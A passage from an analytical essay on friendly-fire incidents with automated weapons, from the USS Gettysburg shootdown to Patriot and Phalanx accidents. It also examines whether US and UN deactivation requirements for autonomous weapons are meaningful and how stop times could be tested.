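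The details are unconfirmed, but they fit an official finding that sailors on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident (quoted in Task & Purpose, *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*).

Eyer also describes an interlock that automatically challenges the target before any shot. The ship's missile system will not fire if the target gives a valid Mode 5 reply. He believes the interlock failed because faulty software was delaying some of the replies. The same software handled the jets' Link 16 position reports and the reports of radar emissions, and it was delaying some of those too. The Gettysburg thus had three ways to recognise a friendly aircraft that could all fail together, much as every destruct command to the runaway Snark depended on one electrical supply.

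Eyer writes that an operator or the admiral could have stopped the engagement, so his claim that these faults made it "inevitable" is too strong.

### Five minutes without an order

An admiral in charge of a carrier group uses what the Navy calls command by negation. The cruiser's captain fights the air battle on his own authority, and the admiral steps in only if he disagrees. If the admiral says nothing, the engagement continues, just as it does in a weapon's automatic mode, where a computer takes the captain's place.

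Investigators found that the carrier's battle watch captain, who stands in for the admiral, gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire "for almost five minutes" after the first report. TWZ writes that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if the calls came from people who could not give a binding order, such as the aircrews. The investigation also concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

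He probably had enough time. The launches were about a minute apart, and the legal officer noticed the friendly markings at 11:25. If the officer, the watch captain, the Gettysburg's captain and the sailor at the firing console had each needed ten seconds to pass on the warning or act on it, the process would have taken 40 seconds. That would have been tight, and impossible if the warning came late in that minute, but five minutes was far too long in either case.

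### Why the second missile missed

The crew of the second jet saw the tanker explode, then saw another missile rise from the Gettysburg and turn towards them. The pilot switched on the afterburners to outrun it. "Give it one more second," he told his weapons officer, who had considered ejecting with him. They watched the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and exploded in the water.

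The Maritime Executive reported early on that the Navy was investigating whether someone on the Gettysburg had saved them by shutting off the missile's guidance. This is technically plausible, because most versions of the SM-2 steer towards the reflection of a radar beam that the ship points at the target. If the crew switches off the beam in time, the missile will probably miss.

The published findings do not support this explanation. At an assumed average speed of 1,000 metres a second, an SM-2 covers 16 kilometres (10 miles) in 16 seconds. Even if the cruiser was several times that distance from the jet, the missile was in the water long before the watch captain's five minutes were up. Someone on the Gettysburg could have broken off the engagement without waiting for an order, but no account of the investigation mentions anyone doing so. The missile kept correcting its course towards the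 jet and passed behind it, which is consistent with the missile running out of fuel while the jet accelerated. The Navy may have blacked out a different explanation.

Earlier in the same conflict, in February 2024, a German warship fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned, Business Insider reported.

### Three jets over Kuwait, March 2026

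At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war against Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six aircrew ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the official statement by the American command in the region, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not specify whether the missiles that hit the F-15Es came from the ground or the air.

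The pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have shot down the three US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. According to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, a single jet may have fired three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* notes that this would help explain how all the crews survived.

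Central Command declined to comment because it was still investigating, and no official finding about the weapon or its mode is known. If the reports are right, a person decided to fire, and an off switch on an automated weapon would have made no difference.

### Stopping before the next shot

After a first mistaken shot, a crew may get new evidence, such as a pilot shouting on the radio or an explosion where a friendly aircraft should be. Commanders can prepare for this, for example by requiring the crew to check with someone outside the ship before firing again at a similar target. During a real attack the delay could be fatal, so the rule would suit a single doubtful track better than an attack by many missiles at once.

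More shots nevertheless followed in all three incidents. The one possible partial success involved a third American aircraft, which the Gettysburg tracked as a target but did not fire at. Someone may have recognised the mistake by then, but the published accounts do not explain why the crew held fire.

The incidents also make crews' decisions about first shots look worse than they are. Crews that correctly hold fire rarely make the news, so nobody can tell from these incidents how often crews decide correctly.

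### Would AI repeat these mistakes?

*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, begins with the Tornado shootdown of 2003 and argues that artificial intelligence will make such errors harder to contain. A model that identifies targets learns from records of past engagements, selected data and simulations. If these contain few examples of an ally's equipment, the model may classify it as hostile with high confidence. Ruzic imagines coalition troops driving a Soviet-designed T-72 tank, which the model classifies as hostile with 89 per cent confidence.

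He worries most that every unit running the same AI model would make the same mistake, faster than people could stop it. He writes that the 2003 failure, by contrast, lay in one battery's identification system.

The first part of this argument is plausible, though his examples are hypothetical. The contrast with 2003 is overstated, because ordinary software also repeats its errors wherever it runs. Two Patriot batteries mislabelled the same F/A-18 in April 2003, and a Navy officer told TWZ that the friend-or-foe problem found on the Gettysburg existed "across the board". AI does add a difficulty, because a trained model usually has no list of criteria to inspect. The British inquiry could read Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile and see that they were too broad, but a trained model's weaknesses may be discovered only when it meets an unfamiliar object.

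New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) came out three days after the Kuwait losses, when nobody had established the cause. It mentioned the report about a Kuwaiti jet but said the consensus pointed to a Patriot missile. It drew a lesson about the failure to rein in errors by people and machines. The incident is weak evidence about AI if a pilot fired, or if a Patriot was responsible but AI had not identified the target.

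The better evidence for the AI warning is that people already trust conventional software too much, as investigators found on the Gettysburg. Requiring a human decision does not remove this problem. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* notes that the U.S. Army now lets Patriot crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of friendly fire. Crews may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and usually do. But the computer classifies each object, and it had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so this rule would have protected neither aircraft. On the Gettysburg, the target was labelled a cruise missile, and a person made the decision to fire.

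The same article describes a proposal by the researcher Larry Lewis that an uncrewed system could move closer and look again instead of firing in self-defence, because losing the machine is less serious than killing a friendly crew. A cruiser can't take that risk because it has hundreds of people aboard.

### The case for better shared tracking

The opposing view is that these crews mainly lacked information that somebody nearby already had. Eyer points to Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar data from many ships and aircraft into one set of tracks. He writes that CEC was not working on the Gettysburg that night, and that a working system would have identified the aircraft exactly and removed any chance of the shootdown.

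The events on the carrier partly support him. A legal officer could see that the supposed missile was friendly, so the strike group needed to get that fact to the cruiser's captain rather than find a better way to identify the object. AI would not obviously have helped, because if the friendly replies were stuck in the ship's computer, a model on board would have lacked them too.

The Gettysburg had two systems for recognising friendly aircraft, Link 16 and the friend-or-foe equipment, and both were unreliable. By Eyer's account, the crew knew that a third, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), was down and did not report it. A shared network like CEC can also spread a wrong label to every unit on it. Such a network would not have helped Iron Dome in 2018, because there was no friendly aircraft to recognise, but a camera or another type of sensor might have.

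Officials told TWZ that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system of its cruisers and destroyers, and had started 15 training initiatives.

A cheaper measure is to make sure that crews know when their equipment is failing. Suppose that an unknown track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and that missiles never answer a friend-or-foe challenge. If no answer comes, then

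chance of a missile = 1 ÷ (1 + share of friendly jets that seem not to answer)

In an example with invented numbers, if the equipment misses only 1 friendly reply in 100, a track that sends no reply is a missile 99 per cent of the time. If it misses half of them, the figure falls to 67 per cent, and the rest are friendly jets. The screen looks the same in both cases. Investigators found that the sailors on the Gettysburg expected their equipment to be working, so they treated the missing reply as much stronger evidence of a missile than it was.

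## Whether deactivation requirements can be met

A deactivation requirement is a rule that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. The USS Gettysburg met such a requirement when it shot down an American jet, in the sense that its captain could have held fire at any moment. Whether such a rule protects anyone depends on what it requires besides a working control.

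### What the texts require

The U.S. Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020. One requires AI to be "governable", which includes "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle sets no time limit and doesn't specify whether a person or a machine must disengage the system. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that drafted the principles in 2019, had proposed "human or automated disengagement or deactivation", wording that would clearly have let an interlock meet the requirement.

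Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, is more specific, and it applies whether or not a weapon uses AI. The 2023 version requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement" or get further operator input. The controls must offer "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". The strongest wording is in the glossary, which defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon has failed, though the directive doesn't define "unacceptable".

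The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, is weaker because it is not legally binding and mentions deactivation only as an example. Under the declaration, states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems".

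### The UN talks after November 2026

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. In December 2025 their group of experts had a working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), under which states should ensure that these weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. The requirement that deactivation be timely goes further than the American principle. The "and/or" would let a state rely on an automatic device without an off switch, but only an automatic device can stop a torpedo that circles back in twenty seconds.

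At the group's last session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates disagreed about whether such measures were obligatory. In a machine transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the measures a minimum baseline. Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances, and Canada also denied that they were cumulative obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) listed the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the elements that states should keep.

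The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs were missing, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control, according to another UN transcript.

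The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. No international treaty yet requires states to make their autonomous weapons stoppable, and there may still be none in 2028.

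### Existence, containment and prevention

All these texts leave room for at least three readings, which differ enormously in what they demand of a weapon and its crew.

The existence reading requires only that the weapon have a stop control. The containment reading also requires that a trained crew be able to use the control in time to prevent further harm once the weapon has done some. The prevention reading requires that the crew be able to use it before the weapon does any harm. Each reading includes the one before it, so a weapon that meets the prevention reading meets all three.

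The existence reading is easy to check, which is probably why organisations drift towards it. Hawley describes a similar case in American air and missile defence, which he says had operated for roughly twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody ever clearly defined. The requirement had little effect on how engineers built the systems or how soldiers used them. Officials confidently declared that they met it even when this meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

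Pakistan's delegate made the related point at the UN talks that if the rule only requires people to act with care, a diligent commander has obeyed it, whatever the weapon was capable of doing. He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. Containment and prevention are both about capacity. Neither can be checked by looking at the console, because both depend on the time needed to stop the weapon, which varies with the crew, the fault and the hour of the night.

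The ICRC's delegate stressed the word "can" in interpreting the UN measures: the user must be able to deactivate the weapon but need not do so. That is reasonable, since no rule should oblige a crew to switch off a defence that is working. But the strength of the requirement then depends on how quickly and in what conditions the user must be able to act, because a crew that can deactivate a weapon given enough time may not be able to do so within eight seconds at three in the morning.

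### The incidents side by side

The table applies the three readings to sixteen incidents. It leaves out the 1999 Global Hawk and 2001 Kodiak missile losses because a stop command caused both. "Time available" is the time in which a stop would have helped, as far as is known.

| Incident | Fault | Time available | Means of stopping | Who acted | Result | Strictest reading met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
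| USS Tang, 1944 | Torpedo circled back | About 20 seconds | None after launch | Crew tried to move the submarine | Submarine sunk | None |
| Hellcat drone, 1956 | Radio control failed | Until the fuel ran out | Rockets from fighters | Two fighter crews | All rockets missed; brush fires | None |
| Snark missile, 1956 | Electrical supply failed | Up to about 4.5 hours | Destruct command | Staff at several range stations | Missile flew on towards Brazil | Existence |
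| USS El Paso, 1989 | Phalanx fired at falling wreckage | One burst | Hold-fire switch | Nobody known | One killed, one injured | Existence; beyond that unclear |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Phalanx locked on to chaff | One brief burst | Hold-fire switch | Nobody known | Four rounds hit USS Missouri | Existence |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Phalanx locked on to the towing aircraft | As long as the officer cared to wait | Delaying the order to fire | Nobody known | Aircraft lost, crew survived | Prevention |
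| Tornado, March 2003 | Aircraft labelled a missile | About a minute, then 17 to 25 seconds of flight | Withholding fire; abort | Nobody | Two killed | Existence; prevention if the error had shown |
| Patriot near Najaf, March 2003 | Radar locked on to an F-16 | Unknown | Consoles, reportedly unattended | F-16 pilot | Radar disabled | Existence |
| F/A-18, April 2003 | False missile track | Unknown before launch, under 10 seconds after | Launchers in standby; abort | Nobody | One killed | Existence; beyond that unclear |
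| Lohatla, 2007 | Gun swung loose | About 2 seconds | Trigger; other controls unreported | Nobody confirmed | Nine killed, fifteen injured | Existence |
| Reaper, 2009 | Lost link, flying towards a border | Unpublished | Fighter's missile, then the restored link | Fighter crew and controllers | Crashed on a remote mountainside | Prevention, with outside help |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Lost-link program failed | At least 10 minutes | Second control station | Operators | Landed safely | Prevention |
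| Iron Dome, 2018 | Gunfire labelled as rockets | 5 seconds | Withholding fire | Nobody known | At least 10 interceptors wasted | Existence; beyond that unclear |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Two jets labelled missiles | About a minute between launches | Withholding fire; hold fire order | An officer noticed; no order followed | One jet lost, one narrowly missed | Prevention, on the official finding |
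| Towed drone boat, June 2025 | Accidental start command | Seconds | Unreported | Nobody known | Support boat capsized | Unclear |
| Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not established | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Three jets lost, crews survived | Unclear |

In at least twelve of the sixteen cases, the weapon had some kind of stop control, so a rule requiring only that one exist would have changed very little. People are known to have stopped the weapon before it hurt anyone in only two cases, the Reaper and the Fire Scout. Both were drones with some distance to fly, which gave the people in charge time to call in a fighter or switch to another ground station.

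The shootdown of Tornado ZG710 is the hardest case to classify. The Patriot crew would easily have passed a test of how fast they responded to an order to hold fire, but they had no sign of a mistake to notice. A requirement that measures only reaction speed would therefore certify a crew in the same position.

(These are all accidents, so the table can't be used to estimate how often stopping works.)

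### Where the record is too thin

No measured stop time is known for any of the sixteen cases. The times in seconds in the table come from survivors' memories, from statements by ministers and spokesmen, or from dividing a distance by a speed.

Published accounts of the Phalanx accidents omit how long the bursts lasted and whether an operator reached for the switch, so "nobody known" may only mean that nobody asked. On the El Paso, containment would have been realistic if five seconds passed between the hit on the drone and the second burst, but impossible if the gap was half a second.

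The time a Patriot missile takes to respond to an abort command is unknown, so the Army board's opinion that the tactical director should have terminated the F/A-18 engagement can't be tested. For Iron Dome, the time between salvos and the reason they ended are unknown. The Kuwait shootdowns can't be used until Central Command finishes its investigation.

### Forty-two rounds

Even a perfect record would leave guns with a problem of arithmetic. Take a twin-barrelled gun that fires 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, the rated speed of the guns at Lohatla. Assume that both barrels fire, that the first shot is the first sign of trouble, and that the operator is superb: 0.8 seconds to notice, 0.5 to decide and 0.7 to hit the switch, with another 0.3 for the gun to respond. The stop time is 2.3 seconds. Then

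rate of fire = 2 × 550 ÷ 60 ≈ 18.3 rounds a second

rounds fired before the stop = 18.3 × 2.3 ≈ 42

At Lohatla, 15 to 20 rounds killed nine people. In the first worked example, the drilled operator needed 4.5 seconds to stop the weapon, which would fire about 82 rounds in that time.

Training can't make an operator fast enough. At 18.3 rounds per second, keeping the burst to five rounds would mean stopping the gun within 5 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 0.27 seconds. A person needs about that long to press a button when a light comes on, even with a finger already in place and no decision to make. With an interlock that cuts the firing circuit a twentieth of a second after the barrel leaves its permitted arc, the gun would fire about one round outside the arc. That round would hit empty ground if the arc ends well short of the next gun. Only an interlock could have kept the damage from this gun small, and a deactivation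 requirement that only a person can fulfil would rule it out.

A missile battery is different because its shots come further apart. The number of additional missiles it launches before a stop is roughly

further launches = stop time ÷ interval between launches, rounded down

If launches are a minute apart, as on the Gettysburg, even the slow operator with a stop time of 8.5 seconds prevents every launch after the first. Containment is quite feasible here because the operator only has to withhold the next missile. If the battery fires a salvo at two-second intervals, however, it behaves like a slow gun, and four more missiles launch before the same operator can stop it. The first missile is also far more destructive than the first round from a gun, and preventing its launch depends on someone doubting the target beforehand.

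### Scharre: judge the damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, built his 2016 report on operational risk around the time it takes people to stop a malfunctioning weapon. If a weapon needs a person's approval for each engagement, the harm ends when the person stops approving. An autonomous weapon with the same fault can keep attacking the wrong targets until somebody regains control or it runs out of ammunition. He therefore judges control by how much damage the weapon could do before people can intervene, which depends on its firepower, range and endurance as well as its off switch.

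He adds that identical weapons may share a fault. Suppose that 20 armed drones have the same one, that each can attack every five minutes, and that their operators need half an hour to regain control. (The figures are invented.) Then

attacks before control returns = 20 × 30 ÷ 5 = 120

The quality of the switch does not affect that total. If each drone may attack only twice before it needs new authorisation, the total falls to 40, which is still dreadful, but commanders know the limit in advance.

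The strongest objection to this measure is that it counts the harm a weapon could do but not the harm it could prevent. A weapon that never fires has the least potential for damage, but it can also leave a crew undefended, as happened on the USS Stark. Considering only worst cases also ignores probability, since a large disaster that almost never happens can be preferable to a small one every year. And a limit on total damage doesn't protect the first victim of a malfunction, because a single engagement can kill someone, as it did Nathan White.

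I think Scharre's measure is still useful, though as one half of a comparison. Estimating the probability of a fault requires predicting faults, which the designers of Patriot and Phalanx did badly, but a weapon's magazine size, range and fuel are known before anything goes wrong.

### Hawley: people can't reliably supervise these systems

Hawley's view that reliable supervisory control is "an unreasonable performance expectation" raises a more fundamental problem, because containment and prevention both depend on human supervisors. Hawley says current systems are stuck in what the design writer Donald Norman called the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. They are still too unreliable to run without people, but people are not good enough at stepping in when something goes wrong. He expects this to last for the foreseeable future.

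If he is right, a rule that relies on an alert operator fails in exactly the cases it was meant to cover. More practice is of limited help because simulators have trouble reproducing the extreme situations where skilled intervention matters, and operators who mostly watch gradually lose the skills they would need to take over.

Some organisations do manage this kind of work. Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay wary and catch small errors before they grow. But he says Army Patriot units did not meet that standard in 2003 and still didn't in 2017, and that it is hard for anyone to stay wary indefinitely.

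A better reply is that supervision doesn't have to be reliable to be worth having. If a crew catches one wrong engagement in three, a third of the victims live. The catch is that commanders may treat the crew as a reason to take more risk. Suppose that, because somebody is watching, they run the system in automatic mode twice as often. Then

harm compared with before = 2 × 2/3 ≈ 1.33

and the supervised system does a third more damage than the unsupervised one did. So an imperfect supervisor is useful as an extra safeguard, and dangerous as the justification for switching to automatic mode.

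### The defenders: automatic defences save lives

At the UN talks, Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people "retain the capacity to give effect" to their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. He gave the hypothetical example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully in that time. He therefore considered the proposal impossible to carry out. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgment through the system's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it.

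Experience supports this position. By 2015 at least 30 countries had supervised automatic defences, according to Scharre and Michael Horowitz, and such systems had been in service for decades. In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, CNN reported. A missile flying just under the speed of sound covers that distance in roughly five seconds. Thirty-seven sailors died on the Stark, whose Phalanx was not in automatic mode, while the three Phalanx accidents in the table killed one person. Even Hawley accepts the argument when it comes to defending against mass missile attacks.

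Directive 3000.09 requires a special senior review for autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

But these weapons spend most of their decades in service waiting. Twenty years on a deck without firing in combat shows that a Phalanx doesn't shoot at random, but very little about how it would respond to a friendly helicopter during an attack. The comparison of deaths is also weak, because automatic mode might not have saved the Stark. Singapore's point about speed is true but not enough to support its case. Norway's delegate replied that the proposal did not require constant direct control. If the law requires a judgment at some moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then. For a ship's gun, that can be an hour before the attack, when an officer blocks the gun from firing towards a neighbouring ship.

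Singapore and Hawley agree that the operator is slow, and the calculation for the twin gun supports this. They disagree about what to do next. The defenders treat this slowness as a reason to relax the requirement, but it could equally be a reason to apply the requirement to the machine and the orders it receives beforehand instead of to the operator.

### What a checkable requirement would specify

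A rule that an inspector could check would start with a measured stop time. Testers would introduce a fault without warning and measure the time from its first sign until the weapon stopped doing harm. Some faults should be wrong labels on a display that otherwise looks right, because a test with only obvious breakdowns would miss failures like the Patriot's. Hawley writes that specialists can't predict when operators will make errors or how many they will make, but are very good at predicting what kinds. Testers could use those predictions to choose which faults to start with.

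The test should use ordinary crews. Hawley wants designers to try out prototypes with expert operators, which makes sense for finding design flaws, but in war the stop time depends on whoever is on shift. The test also has to include attacks that the crew should let the weapon engage. Otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by halting every engagement, even though doing that in war could lose the ship.

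An average isn't enough, since the slow cases do the killing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that crews stop the weapon in time on at least 90 per cent of occasions, testers need 29 independent trials without a failure, because

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

which is just under 5 per cent. For 99 per cent of occasions they need 299. The smaller number is an inconvenience for a test programme. The larger one is expensive, and probably means simulators for most of the trials.

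The stop must also be independent of whatever has failed. Testers can check this by disabling the main power, the computer and the radio one at a time and ordering a stop each time. The Snark would have failed such a test on the ground if someone had lowered the voltage. Where the failure is a wrong label, independence requires a second source of information that doesn't pass through the same software, and a person with the authority to act on it.

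Limits on rounds and area restrict a weapon even when nobody notices a malfunction. The UN draft of December 2025 included restrictions on duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. The chair's later wording left out the number of engagements, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but valued the concrete guidance that the explicit wording gave, and described a limit after which the weapon would need some kind of reauthorisation. The three were right to ask, because a numerical limit can be tested and leaves less room for dispute than "scale of operation". However, a low limit could leave a ship defenceless halfway through a mass attack, so commanders would need to be able to raise it beforehand, on the record.

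Finally, the rule would name the state the weapon should end up in and require a test of it. The UN draft called for realistic simulations of use. A later version dropped "realistic", and one delegation wanted the word restored, according to a United Nations transcript. The word matters a good deal for safe states, because a single drone boat idling on an empty test range will pass. To catch what went wrong in the May 2025 trial, the test needs the whole group of boats, some passing traffic, and no more tow boats than the navy would have nearby in actual use.
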